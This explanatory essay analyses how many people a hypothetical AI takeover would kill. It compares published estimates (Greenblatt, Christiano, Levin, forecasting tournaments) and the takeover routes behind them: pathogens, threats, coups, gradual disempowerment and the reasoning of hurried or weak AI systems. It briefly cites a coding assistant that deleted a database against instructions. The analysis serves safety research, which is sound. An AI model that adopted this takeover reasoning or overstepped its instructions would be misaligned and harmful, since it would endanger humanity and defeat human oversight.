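# How many people an AI takeover would kill: violence compared with the collapse of food, health care and infrastructure

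## What counts as an AI takeover, and as a death caused by one?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, acting against their developers' intentions, gain effectively all power over human affairs. Published estimates of how many people it would kill range from almost nobody to everybody. Much of that range reflects disagreement about what powerful AI systems would do. Some of it arises because people define a takeover, and a death caused by one, in different ways, and count deaths over different periods. The toll after one month can be a small fraction of the toll after a year.

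### Takeover, loss of control and disempowerment

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a fairly strict definition of AI takeover in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). The AI systems must go egregiously against their developer's intentions, be under no other human group's control, and seize effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation, but they need not kill anyone. The definition excludes a coup by a general using obedient AI systems, because a human is in charge. It also excludes cases where AI systems buy their power from people and largely keep their side of the bargain, and futures in which emulated human minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

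Loss of control is the wider class of events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and takeover is its extreme form. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found that they do not cover the same events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Taken literally, that includes a coding assistant that wiped a company's database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, uses a much narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

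To put some order into this, Stix and colleagues read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They placed each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic cost standing in for both. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. Its cost stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold that the researchers adapted from a US government risk assessment.
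- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can contain it in the end, perhaps at enormous cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, and the other four end in extinction. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system helps terrorist groups to release biological weapons across the world at the same time. In another, AI systems seize control of power grids and cause longer and longer blackouts. A third ends with people shutting down an automated economy, which leads to decades of deprivation and possibly famine. Civilisation survives all of these, though a great many people might die. Failed takeover attempts belong in the same category, and Greenblatt notes that they too could kill many people.

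The three degrees do not translate into death tolls, however, because dollar costs are a poor guide to the number of deaths. Stix and colleagues put the cost of the terrorist scenario at $14.4 trillion, by analogy with Covid-19, and the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion. That makes extinction about 38 times as costly, yet Covid-19 killed far fewer than one person in 38.

A takeover that killed nobody would also fit awkwardly into this scheme, since it would be permanent without being deadly. Its effect is usually called disempowerment, which means that people lose control of their collective future, whether or not anything kills them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Humanity might stay numerous and even prosperous while losing every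 realistic means of changing course. Every takeover disempowers people, but disempowerment can also happen without one, if institutions gradually hand over decisions until nobody can take them back. Extinction means that every human is dead, so a catastrophe that killed seven billion people but left survivors would not count.

### Intent and mechanism

Arguments about whether an AI would kill people tend to merge the question of whether the deaths would be deliberate with the question of what would physically cause them. A death is deliberate if the AI system chose an action because the action would kill. A death is direct if it comes from violence or a weapon, including a released pathogen, and indirect if it comes from the loss of food, water, power, medical care or public order. Direct and indirect deaths can each be deliberate or not, which gives four combinations.

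| | The AI system aims at the deaths | The AI system does not aim at the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | It releases an engineered pathogen to remove people who could resist it. | It escalates a military conflict, and two countries bomb each other's cities. |
| **Indirect** | It halts grain shipments in order to starve a country that resists. | It locks staff out of hospital computers while pursuing another goal, and patients die untreated. |

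Three of the four cases have counterparts among the examples that Stix and colleagues collected. The pathogen appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI quietly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. The bombing is the researchers' own illustration of a bounded event. The officers who order the strikes mean to kill, but the table's columns cover only the AI system's aims. The hospital case follows a scenario in which a cybersecurity system treats human delays as a risk, locks out the administrators, and keeps optimising security while hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. The fourth case, deliberate famine, is the easiest to overlook because "killing" suggests weapons and "famine" suggests an accident, but human armies have long starved besieged cities on purpose.

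"Aim" need not imply anything like hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system which ranks actions by how well they serve an objective can choose a harmful action without hostility or consciousness. An action can be deliberate in the table's sense simply because deaths were useful to the plan.

Whether an AI system would try to kill people depends on its goals and its strategic position, and history offers little direct evidence about either. But past blackouts and blockades can inform estimates of how many people die when the power stays off for a month, because that depends on generators, insulin, water pumps and grain stores, no matter who cut the power. Intent also affects what happens after a disaster begins, since an AI system that caused a famine by accident might let relief convoys through if they barely hindered it, while one that caused the famine on purpose would presumably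 stop them.

A third mechanism, by-product deaths, applies mainly after a takeover is complete, when AI industry makes the Earth unliveable or takes what people need. Greenblatt gives boiling oceans and the dismantling of the biosphere for energy and materials as possible effects of industrial expansion, the very fast growth of AI-run factories, mines and power plants. Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* starts from this kind of case and argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it anyway. A capable AI system would foresee such deaths, so they would hardly be accidents, but killing would not be the purpose. The line between by-product and indirect deaths can be thin. Starvation is an indirect death if a struggle for power has stopped the trade in fertiliser, but a by-product death if solar panels have covered the fields.

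Greenblatt instead sorts deaths by the AI's reasons: killing helps it take or keep power, its industrial expansion kills people as a side effect, or it wants people dead. This scheme suits a discussion of motives, but it has no separate category for people who die because hospitals and food supplies fail during the takeover, so it doesn't show how many people would die this way.

### Excess deaths and the time window

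People die every day without any catastrophe, so a death toll needs a baseline. Excess deaths are those above the number expected without the event. The updated figures in *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or roughly 5 million a month, in a world of about 8.2 billion people.

Suppose that weapons kill 20 million people in the first month of a takeover and hunger kills another 180 million over the next eleven months. A one-month count would include about 25 million deaths, of which 20 million are excess. A one-year count would include about 260 million deaths, of which 200 million are excess (slightly fewer in practice, since some of the victims would have died that year anyway). Short counts include deaths from weapons but miss most deaths from hunger and untreated disease, so they overstate the share of deaths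 caused by violence and understate the total.

Subtracting the deaths expected without a takeover stops making sense over a window of 300 years. At the 2025 rate, about 19 billion people would die in that time, more than half of them people who have not yet been born. If a takeover killed everyone in its first year, the total would be only 8.2 billion, and the excess would be about *minus* 11 billion. Counting only people alive today makes the excess zero, because barring enormous advances in medicine they would all be dead by then anyway. A reader commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made much the same point, and distinguished people dying early and suddenly from people never being born, two losses that a long window blurs.

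Long windows therefore need a test of cause instead of a subtraction. Greenblatt includes one in his definition of extinction, which requires that every human be dead within 300 years of the takeover and that the takeover be the cause. That period is long enough to include slow endings, such as a remnant population that dwindles over several generations. His estimate of fatalities covers only people alive now and has no stated time limit, though human lifespans impose one.

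### When a living person counts as dead

Greenblatt's definition of death also includes any change that an AI makes to people without their informed consent, if they would consider it as bad as dying or if it turns them into radically different people. His example, which he thinks unlikely, is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them approve of it. Uploading, in which the AI scans a person's brain and runs it as software, counts as death only if the person did not consent to it and would not be fine with it on reflection.

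This can change whether a given future counts as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction biologically, as the point at which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. If every human chose to become software, humanity would be extinct by their definition but not by Greenblatt's. If an AI forcibly altered the minds of all eight billion people so much that they were no longer the same people, Greenblatt would count that as extinction even though their bodies were still alive.

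Much of the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was about forced uploading. One participant thought that most people, given their current beliefs, would consider it closer to death than to survival, even if they might later come to accept it. Greenblatt replied that this makes little difference to his numbers, partly because keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources than keeping them as uploads. He did accept that a person whose upload is never run again is dead. If he is right that the effect is small, his figures remain roughly comparable with death tolls from wars and famines, which count physical deaths.

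### Conditional estimates and expected fatalities

A conditional estimate gives the death toll if a takeover happens. An unconditional estimate multiplies that toll by the chance of a takeover. Readers easily confuse the two. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* had to search back through it to find out which kind its conclusion gave, and Greenblatt added the words "conditional on AI takeover" at that reader's request.

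He concludes that there is about a 25% chance of extinction and that expected fatalities are about 50%. Expected fatalities are the average share of people killed, with each outcome weighted by its probability. This figure is higher than the chance of extinction because it includes deaths in outcomes where humanity survives. For example, a takeover might be equally likely to kill everyone, 80% of people, 20% of people, or nobody. The chance of extinction would then be 25%, and expected fatalities would be (100 + 80 + 20 + 0) ÷ 4 = 50%.

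The expected death toll of 50% of 8.2 billion people, or 4.1 billion, is an average of four very different outcomes, none of which kills that many. If the takeover itself has a one-in-ten chance of happening, the unconditional chance of extinction by this route falls to 2.5% and expected fatalities fall to 5%, or 410 million people, while the conditional figures stay the same. Two forecasters can therefore agree completely about what a takeover would do and still publish numbers ten times apart. Different time windows can widen the gap. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against directly combining probabilities that rest on different starting events, time horizons or definitions of the endpoint.

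## What death tolls have been estimated?

Only a few people have published an estimate of how many would die if AI systems took over. Many more have given a probability of "doom", a word that often covers futures in which nobody dies. Those who have estimated the toll tend to treat it as a side question, because they think a takeover would be disastrous whether or not it killed most people. Greenblatt calls his estimate low-effort notes and doubts that anyone should act very differently if the expected share of deaths were 90% instead of 25%. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, published a set of estimates in 2023 and asked readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure. The calculations still show where the deaths in each estimate come from.

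### Greenblatt's estimate of one half

In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated in a Redwood Research publication that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of people in expectation and would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He bases these totals on three causes of death.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people it kills |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | about 30% |
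| An AI system's active wish to kill people | 4% | about 7% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% |
| All three, multiplied out | about 22% | about 51% |
| Greenblatt's stated totals | about 25% | about 50% |

The 7% is inferred from Greenblatt's estimates. He gives an 8% chance that an active motive causes many deaths, presumably including the 4% chance that it kills everyone. If "many" means more than half of humanity, an active motive would kill between 6% and 8% of people on average.

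Multiplying the chances of survival combines the rows. Humanity survives if it escapes all three causes, and the chance of that is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.78, which leaves a 22% chance of extinction. A randomly chosen person's chance of survival is 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.93, or about 0.49, so about 51% of people die. These calculations treat the causes as independent, which they probably aren't, since an AI system that cares about people is less likely to kill them for any reason. But Greenblatt's takeover figures apply only to cases in which industry has not already caused extinction, which limits how far the causes can overlap. His inputs give a chance of extinction between 19% and 23%, whatever one assumes about the remaining overlap. His 25% is therefore rounded up slightly, while his 50% is about right if the causes are independent.

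Greenblatt derives the largest row from a few guesses. He thinks it 85% likely that AI systems will have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they care a little or because someone else would reward them for it. After allowing for AI systems that care a great deal, he sees about a 15% chance that this motive is too weak. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that the motive saves people and a 28% chance that it doesn't. He lowers the 28% to 25% because some AI systems might not want rapid growth at all. This is his estimate of the chance that industry kills a high fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The average of about 30% consists of those 15 points, another 7 from cases where most but not all people die, and roughly 7 more from cases where a smaller share does.

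Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself would kill a quarter of humanity on average, about 2 billion people, but he thinks the real number could be a majority of people or almost nobody. When a reader asked about timing, he said he had imagined most of the deaths coming within a few years, though full extinction might take much longer.

Greenblatt has since become more pessimistic. In the discussion under his notes, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25%. He added that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change. He did not recompute his totals there, but if both new figures refer to industrial expansion, replacing 15% with 25% raises the overall chance of extinction to about 32% and the average share killed to about 57%. He had written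 in the notes' subtitle that literal extinction "seems unlikely", which somewhat understates a chance of about one in three.

A reader on Redwood Research's site shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but saw at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about people even a little. Greenblatt accepts that industrial expansion would kill everyone if nothing motivated the AI systems to prevent it. If the chance of surviving industrial expansion is 15% rather than his 70%, and nothing else changes, the average share of people killed rises from half to about 90%.

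### Estimates close to everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give no percentage. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps people alive. They compare the book's title to shouting "you'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The shout allows for a miracle at the hospital, so the title does not express complete certainty. In their main scenario, people die as a by-product of an AI system consuming the Earth for resources.

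They predict what will follow if people rush to build AI that is smarter than humans, and a takeover is part of that prediction, whereas Greenblatt starts from a completed takeover. He finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone, so the two sides would still disagree if both assumed a takeover.

John Clark Levin, who wrote a reply to Greenblatt in 2026, also arrives at a very high conditional figure, though from a much more hopeful view of the future as a whole. Levin gives these probabilities:

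- 29% that humanity goes extinct, or that AI keeps only a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions
- 8% that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people
- 63% that it kills less than 1%

Levin then puts expected fatalities, conditional on takeover, at around 89%. The three probabilities add up to 100%, so they cover every future, with or without a takeover. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group of futures, expected fatalities across all futures are 29% plus 4%, or 33%. Getting to 89% requires excluding the 63% group and dividing 33% by the remaining 37%. This is a reconstruction, since Levin does not show the calculation.

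If the reconstruction is right, the 89% depends on a strong assumption that practically no takeover would kill fewer than 1% of people. If 10 of the 63 points instead belonged to takeovers that killed hardly anyone, expected fatalities given takeover would be 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. Levin offers several arguments that a toll in the middle of the range is unlikely, but these can't show whether a takeover would be nearly bloodless.

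### Christiano's figures from 2023

Three years before Levin, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies that about half of takeovers would kill most of humanity. The 11% covers only the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, but the two figures are comparable because Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk fell in the same period. He gave a separate 9% chance that most people would die in that decade for other reasons, such as a more destructive kind of war.

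Christiano's 50% is the probability that a majority dies, while Greenblatt's is the average share of people killed. If a takeover were certain to kill 40% of people, Christiano's measure would be 0% and Greenblatt's would be 40%. However, Christiano told a reader that his probability for "most humans die" was fairly close to his estimate of the average share killed.

Others have given similar estimates. One researcher, who replied to Christiano with a 24% chance of takeover, thought many humans would still live reasonable lives in about half of those scenarios. Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, said in 2026 that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimate, and put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. Together, these two estimates imply expected deaths of about 17% of the population, or roughly 1.4 billion people, after allowing for the chance that no takeover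 happens.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because these people read and argue with one another, and because Christiano and Greenblatt both rely on the idea that AI systems would need only a slight reason to spare people. If that idea is wrong, both their estimates are far too low.

### A tenth of humanity, or all of it

Forecasting tournaments, unlike individual guesses, give every forecaster the same number of deaths to consider. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) estimated the probability of catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. The median specialist gave a 12% probability of an AI catastrophe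 by 2100 and a 3% probability of extinction because of AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

The specialists thought extinction about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe, and the superforecasters thought it less than a fifth as likely. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any one forecaster believed, but both groups seem to have expected that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, the species would probably survive. In Levin's figures, however, nearly everybody dies in 29 out of 37, or 78%, of the futures in which superintelligence kills more than 1% of people. Few forecasters discuss this disagreement about how many people a disaster would kill, which is separate from the disagreement about how likely a disaster is.

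The tournament doesn't give a toll for a takeover, however. Its catastrophes could include people using AI to make weapons, and a takeover that killed 5% of humanity would not count. Combining its results with another group's forecast of takeover doesn't solve the problem. An estimate by 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Dividing the superforecasters' 2.13% by that 25% would suggest that fewer than one takeover in ten kills even a tenth of humanity, but the quotient mostly reflects the two groups' disagreement about whether AI is dangerous.

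Newer forecasts use the same threshold. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ninth round of a continuing panel survey, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first from any source and then directly caused by AI. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts thought there was a 0.3% chance that AI would cause such a disaster before the end of 2030, rising to 2% for 2050. The specialists of 2022 had said 0.35% and 5% for the same dates. Different people took part, so the drop may not mean that anybody changed their mind, but the newer forecasts are no closer to the much higher numbers that some employees of AI companies give.

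### Why most "p(doom)" figures cannot answer the question

People in the AI field use p(doom) for their personal best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In 2023, Christiano gave four probabilities that could each have been reported as his p(doom): 46% that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% for a takeover, 20% for most people dying from any cause in those ten years, and 11% for most people dying because of a takeover.

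People also change the meaning of numbers when they repeat them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute, whose staff work on this kind of question, reported the same 25% as a chance of human extinction.

The biggest surveys combine extinction with other outcomes in one question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and in September 2026 it released answers that it had collected in December 2024. The 1,580 respondents in its analysis had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about one in ten of those invited had replied. The general question about the worst outcomes covered human extinction *or* a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment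 of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, points out that these figures are not chances of extinction alone.

A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. It reports the answers of 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security and agreed to have their answers published. The median probability they gave for either outcome before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence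 on it, so the respondents did not all define disempowerment the same way.

A death toll can't be calculated from a single probability that covers both extinction and a takeover that kills nobody. Two respondents could both answer 25%, for example, but one might assign 24 percentage points to extinction and 1 to the bloodless takeover, while the other might do the reverse. If either outcome occurred, the first respondent's expected death toll would be 96% of people and the second's would be 4%.

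A study by MIT FutureTech used an even broader definition, and its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and a purely financial disaster would qualify even if nobody died.

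David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, tried to separate mass death from disempowerment in an online poll in December 2025. He asked for the mildest scenario that people would still call doom, and about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment. He also asked how likely mass loss of life would be if someone builds artificial general intelligence, and how likely disempowerment without it would be. The median answer was 15% for each, which would make the two outcomes about equally likely, though Denkenberger himself thought disempowerment without mass death was much more likely. Only 12 people answered the question about mass death, and no more than seven answered the one about disempowerment. That is too few to measure opinion, but the questions were better than those in surveys a hundred times larger because they separated the two outcomes.

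### The statements of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, but it gave no death toll. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and wrote that AI "could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He was not speaking for the company, and he later said that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

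Hubinger's figure is clearly about death, but it is not conditional on a takeover, and he did not say alongside it how likely he thought a takeover was. If he thinks a takeover has a 20% chance of happening in that decade, and that extinction would come only through a takeover, then his 10% implies that at least half of takeovers would kill everybody. If he thinks the chance is 40%, it implies at least a quarter. His statement therefore doesn't show whether he is more or less pessimistic than Greenblatt about what happens after AI systems gain control.

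In the same week, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. In a footnote, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Those percentages don't estimate the share of people who would die, and "could" is compatible with almost any toll.

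By November he had become gloomier, telling a podcast that the chance of a takeover over the following year looked more like 10% than 1% (reported in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). At a lecture in Toronto, he said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (quoted in Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so for an AI accident to overtake it, a typical listener's chance of dying in one would have to be at least about one in five. But that is a lifetime risk, and it doesn't measure how many takeovers would be deadly.

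Another of Christiano's figures from the lecture also combines deaths with other harms. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" for misaligned AI preventing people from living normally within a year, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. The collateral damage could presumably come from a failed takeover or from an incident with no takeover attempt.

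Some critics think that nobody should rely on any of these probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that they come from no validated model or method, so putting a number on a vague intuition makes it look like a measurement. One of the essay's two authors advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so the objection is not to forecasting in general. Some forecasters more or less agree. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the chance of AI causing extinction at 10–20%, said that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

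The objection is sound for the headline totals, and it applies fully to Greenblatt's 85%, because nobody has observed what a superintelligent system would care about. It is weaker against estimates of deaths from blackouts or famine, because past disasters offer some evidence about those.

### Weapons or hunger?

Almost none of the published estimates separates killings with weapons from deaths caused by the collapse of food, health care and infrastructure. Greenblatt's 25% for the takeover itself covers both. Levin's three bands, Christiano's "most humans die" and the tournament forecasts also include deaths regardless of cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer question uses the word "directly", but the word refers to whether AI caused the catastrophe, so a famine could presumably qualify.

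The same death toll can describe very different disasters. A toll of 25% could mean that weapons killed 2% of people and hunger and disease killed another 23%, or that an engineered pandemic killed all 25%. Stored food, spare generators and relief convoys might save hundreds of millions of people in the first case, but would save far fewer in the second.

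## Would an AI have to kill people to take control?

Greenblatt's estimate that the takeover itself would kill a quarter of humanity is an average over very different ways an AI could gain power. Some would hardly work without mass death, while others would work best if nobody died until the AI had taken control.

| Route | How an AI system gains control | Deaths the route requires |
|---|---|---|
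| Open conflict | It destroys or disables whoever could stop it | Anywhere from thousands to billions, depending on the resistance |
| Threats | Governments give in to avoid an attack | None if the threat works, perhaps many if it doesn't |
| Coup-like seizure | It captures the institutions that command armies, money and communications | Few or none |
| Gradual disempowerment | People hand over work and decisions piece by piece until they can't take them back | None during the handover |

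The last column gives only the deaths required for each route. An AI system could also kill people unnecessarily or by accident. The routes can overlap. For example, a system might gather influence for years, seize the remaining institutions in a week, and then threaten the countries that still resisted.

### Weak and hurried AI systems

The stronger an AI system is, the less it gains from killing. Christiano has argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard itself against humanity with far less than a trillionth of its resources, and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. A weak system would need a larger share of its resources to protect itself. It may have no reliable way to stop people from fighting back except to kill them, and it may have to carry out a threat before governments believe it. Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, likewise predicts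 that less powerful AI systems would probably kill a larger share of people. The killing could also continue after a partial victory, because if people still posed a slight threat, exterminating most of them might improve the system's odds of staying in power.

A reader of the notes thought that this reasoning covers almost every realistic case. The reader argued that an AI system only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems that people might build, and that an engineered virus would deal with all of these threats at once. On this view, a system could safely leave people alive only if it became overwhelmingly powerful almost overnight, which the reader noted Greenblatt considers unlikely. Greenblatt replied that a system could build up control slowly instead, and that mass killing partway through would provoke a stronger response.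 He also asked how much safer an AI system would be after killing 90% of people rather than 30%. The difference is probably small if the people who could launch missiles or train a rival AI are a tiny minority and the system can find them. But a pathogen can't easily target them, so a system that relied on one might kill billions of people to reach a few thousand.

Hurry, like weakness, makes violence more likely. Denkenberger points out that developers usually shut a model down not long after they release it, so a system with its own goals may have reason to act soon, even at poor odds. Suppose a slow, nonviolent plan would work 90% of the time if the system could finish it, but there is a 50% chance that the developer replaces the system first. The plan's chance of success is then 45%. A violent plan that could start today and works 50% of the time is slightly better, though it would be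 much worse without the deadline. Denkenberger thinks that a system that had copied itself out of its developer's reach could afford to wait and improve, which would make violence less likely. He also thinks that blackmail might be enough for a hurried system to succeed.

Some kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An AI system that cares mainly about the near future gains less from controlling the distant future, and Greenblatt expects it to be more willing to accept a deal with people. Hurried takeovers might therefore be rarer than patient ones but kill more people when they happen.

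### Rival systems and failed attempts

Even if most AI systems would gain nothing from mass killing, one exception could be enough to cause it. Suppose each uncontrolled system has a 5% chance of being in a position where a pandemic would help it. The chance that at least one system is in that position is about 40% with ten systems and about 64% with twenty. This is roughly why Greenblatt expects more deaths if there are many rogue AIs in different situations. The calculation assumes that the systems' positions are independent, which would be wrong for a thousand copies of the same model with the same goals. Systems that needed people alive might also stop others from releasing a pathogen.

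Another reader of the notes argued that each misaligned system would find a risky plan today more attractive than a safe one next year, because a competitor might move first. The reader worried most that a system might start a nuclear war by breaking into military software or faking human orders, provided that enough robots, power sources and factories survived for it to rebuild.

Deaths from failed takeover attempts are easy to leave out. If three attempts each killed 1% of humanity and a fourth succeeded without killing anyone, the takeover's death toll, including the failures, would be about 3% of the population, or nearly 250 million people. Greenblatt's estimate includes deaths from failed attempts that precede a takeover. But if people kept control in the end, any estimate conditional on takeover would exclude the same deaths from the three failed attempts.

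Early failed attempts might also save lives. Denkenberger notes that a failed attempt could make people more careful by serving as a warning. Greenblatt points out that safety measures that can't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce the deaths from failed attempts before it. Even a security system that stops only clumsy attackers would be worth having, since they may be the most likely to cause a massacre.

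### How deadly are coups?

Greenblatt keeps his estimate for the takeover itself fairly low partly because human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count 492 attempted or successful coups between 1950 and October 2023, according to Voice of America. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, collected data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that people died in just under half of them.

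For Africa, Marshall, in *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004*, gives the deaths event by event. Counting only the events with a casualty figure produces this comparison:

| | Successful coups | Failed coups |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a casualty figure | 55 | 100 |
| Killed nobody | 33 (60%) | 46 (46%) |
| Killed more than 100 people | 4 (7%) | 10 (10%) |
| Deadliest event | 6,000 deaths (Burundi, 1996) | 150,000 deaths (Burundi, 1993) |

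The median number of deaths across all 155 events is zero, but the mean is about 1,100, mostly because a single failed coup accounts for roughly 90% of the deaths. In October 1993, soldiers in Burundi murdered the elected president. The coup collapsed, and 150,000 people died in the ethnic massacres that followed, when nobody was fully in control. That was some 2.5% of Burundi's population of about six million, and the same share of the world today would be about 200 million people. Greenblatt is right that a typical coup is nearly bloodless, but expected fatalities also depend on the worst cases, and in this list the worst case dominates.

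About a third of the successful coups on Marshall's list have no casualty figure. Coup data also leave out the seizures of power that tend to be bloodiest. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) defines a coup as a forceful seizure of office by a faction within the country's own elites, which excludes invasions, revolutions and victories in civil wars. The list therefore omits the Khmer Rouge's capture of Cambodia in 1975 and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. An AI system that had already worked its way into governments and armies might resemble an elite faction, while one that had to defeat them from outside would be closer to an invader. But invasions needn't be bloody. American troops entered Haiti unopposed in 1994, and its military rulers resigned three weeks later.

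Deaths that come months after a takeover are also easy to miss. Aaskoven and Bjørnskov's *Repression after Coups* finds that coups in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 tend to lead to more repression, especially when they topple left-wing governments, whose supporters often belong to organisations that can mobilise large crowds. If the pattern carries over, an AI system would have more reason to use violence where people could organise against it, even after it had taken over the government.

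Whether the analogy holds depends on why coups are usually restrained. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each military unit tries to guess what the others will do so that it ends up on the winning side. That is why plotters rush to capture radio stations. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers told Singh they were reluctant to put their soldiers in needless danger or to fire on fellow soldiers. An AI system might be very good at coordination, since it could forge orders and control what each unit hears. But a system that fights with drones has no obvious equivalent of the officers' reluctance.

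De Bruin's results suggest that the level of violence also depends on the losing side. Coups against military rulers are less violent than coups against civilian dictators, because military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed and tend to fare better after losing power. Coups led by senior officers also involve less bloodshed than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Applied to AI, this suggests that fewer people would die if governments could see that they had lost and expected to survive surrender. An overwhelmingly strong system could easily show governments that they had lost, but it would be harder to convince them that they would survive, because nobody would have much reason to believe its promises.

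### Rulers without subjects

The main objection to the coup analogy is that a human usurper wants a country to rule, and killing the population would destroy much of its value, whereas an AI system might have no use for subjects. Greenblatt agrees that indiscriminate killing doesn't help human plotters but might help an AI. However, he points out that rulers of countries that live off minerals need very few of their citizens, and he still thinks avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for whoever is seizing power. A reader replied that such rulers have to sell their minerals abroad and that mass murder brings sanctions. An AI system taking over the whole world would not need trading partners.

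The objection removes one reason for restraint, but massacres would still provoke resistance. A government that would tolerate a slow loss of influence might destroy data centres if a plague killed a tenth of its people. Killing can also drive away human allies, whom Greenblatt thinks an AI system might need for a transitional period. These reasons apply only while people can still resist or help, so they support the prediction that a careful AI system would kill few people *during* a takeover but give almost no indication of what it would do afterwards.

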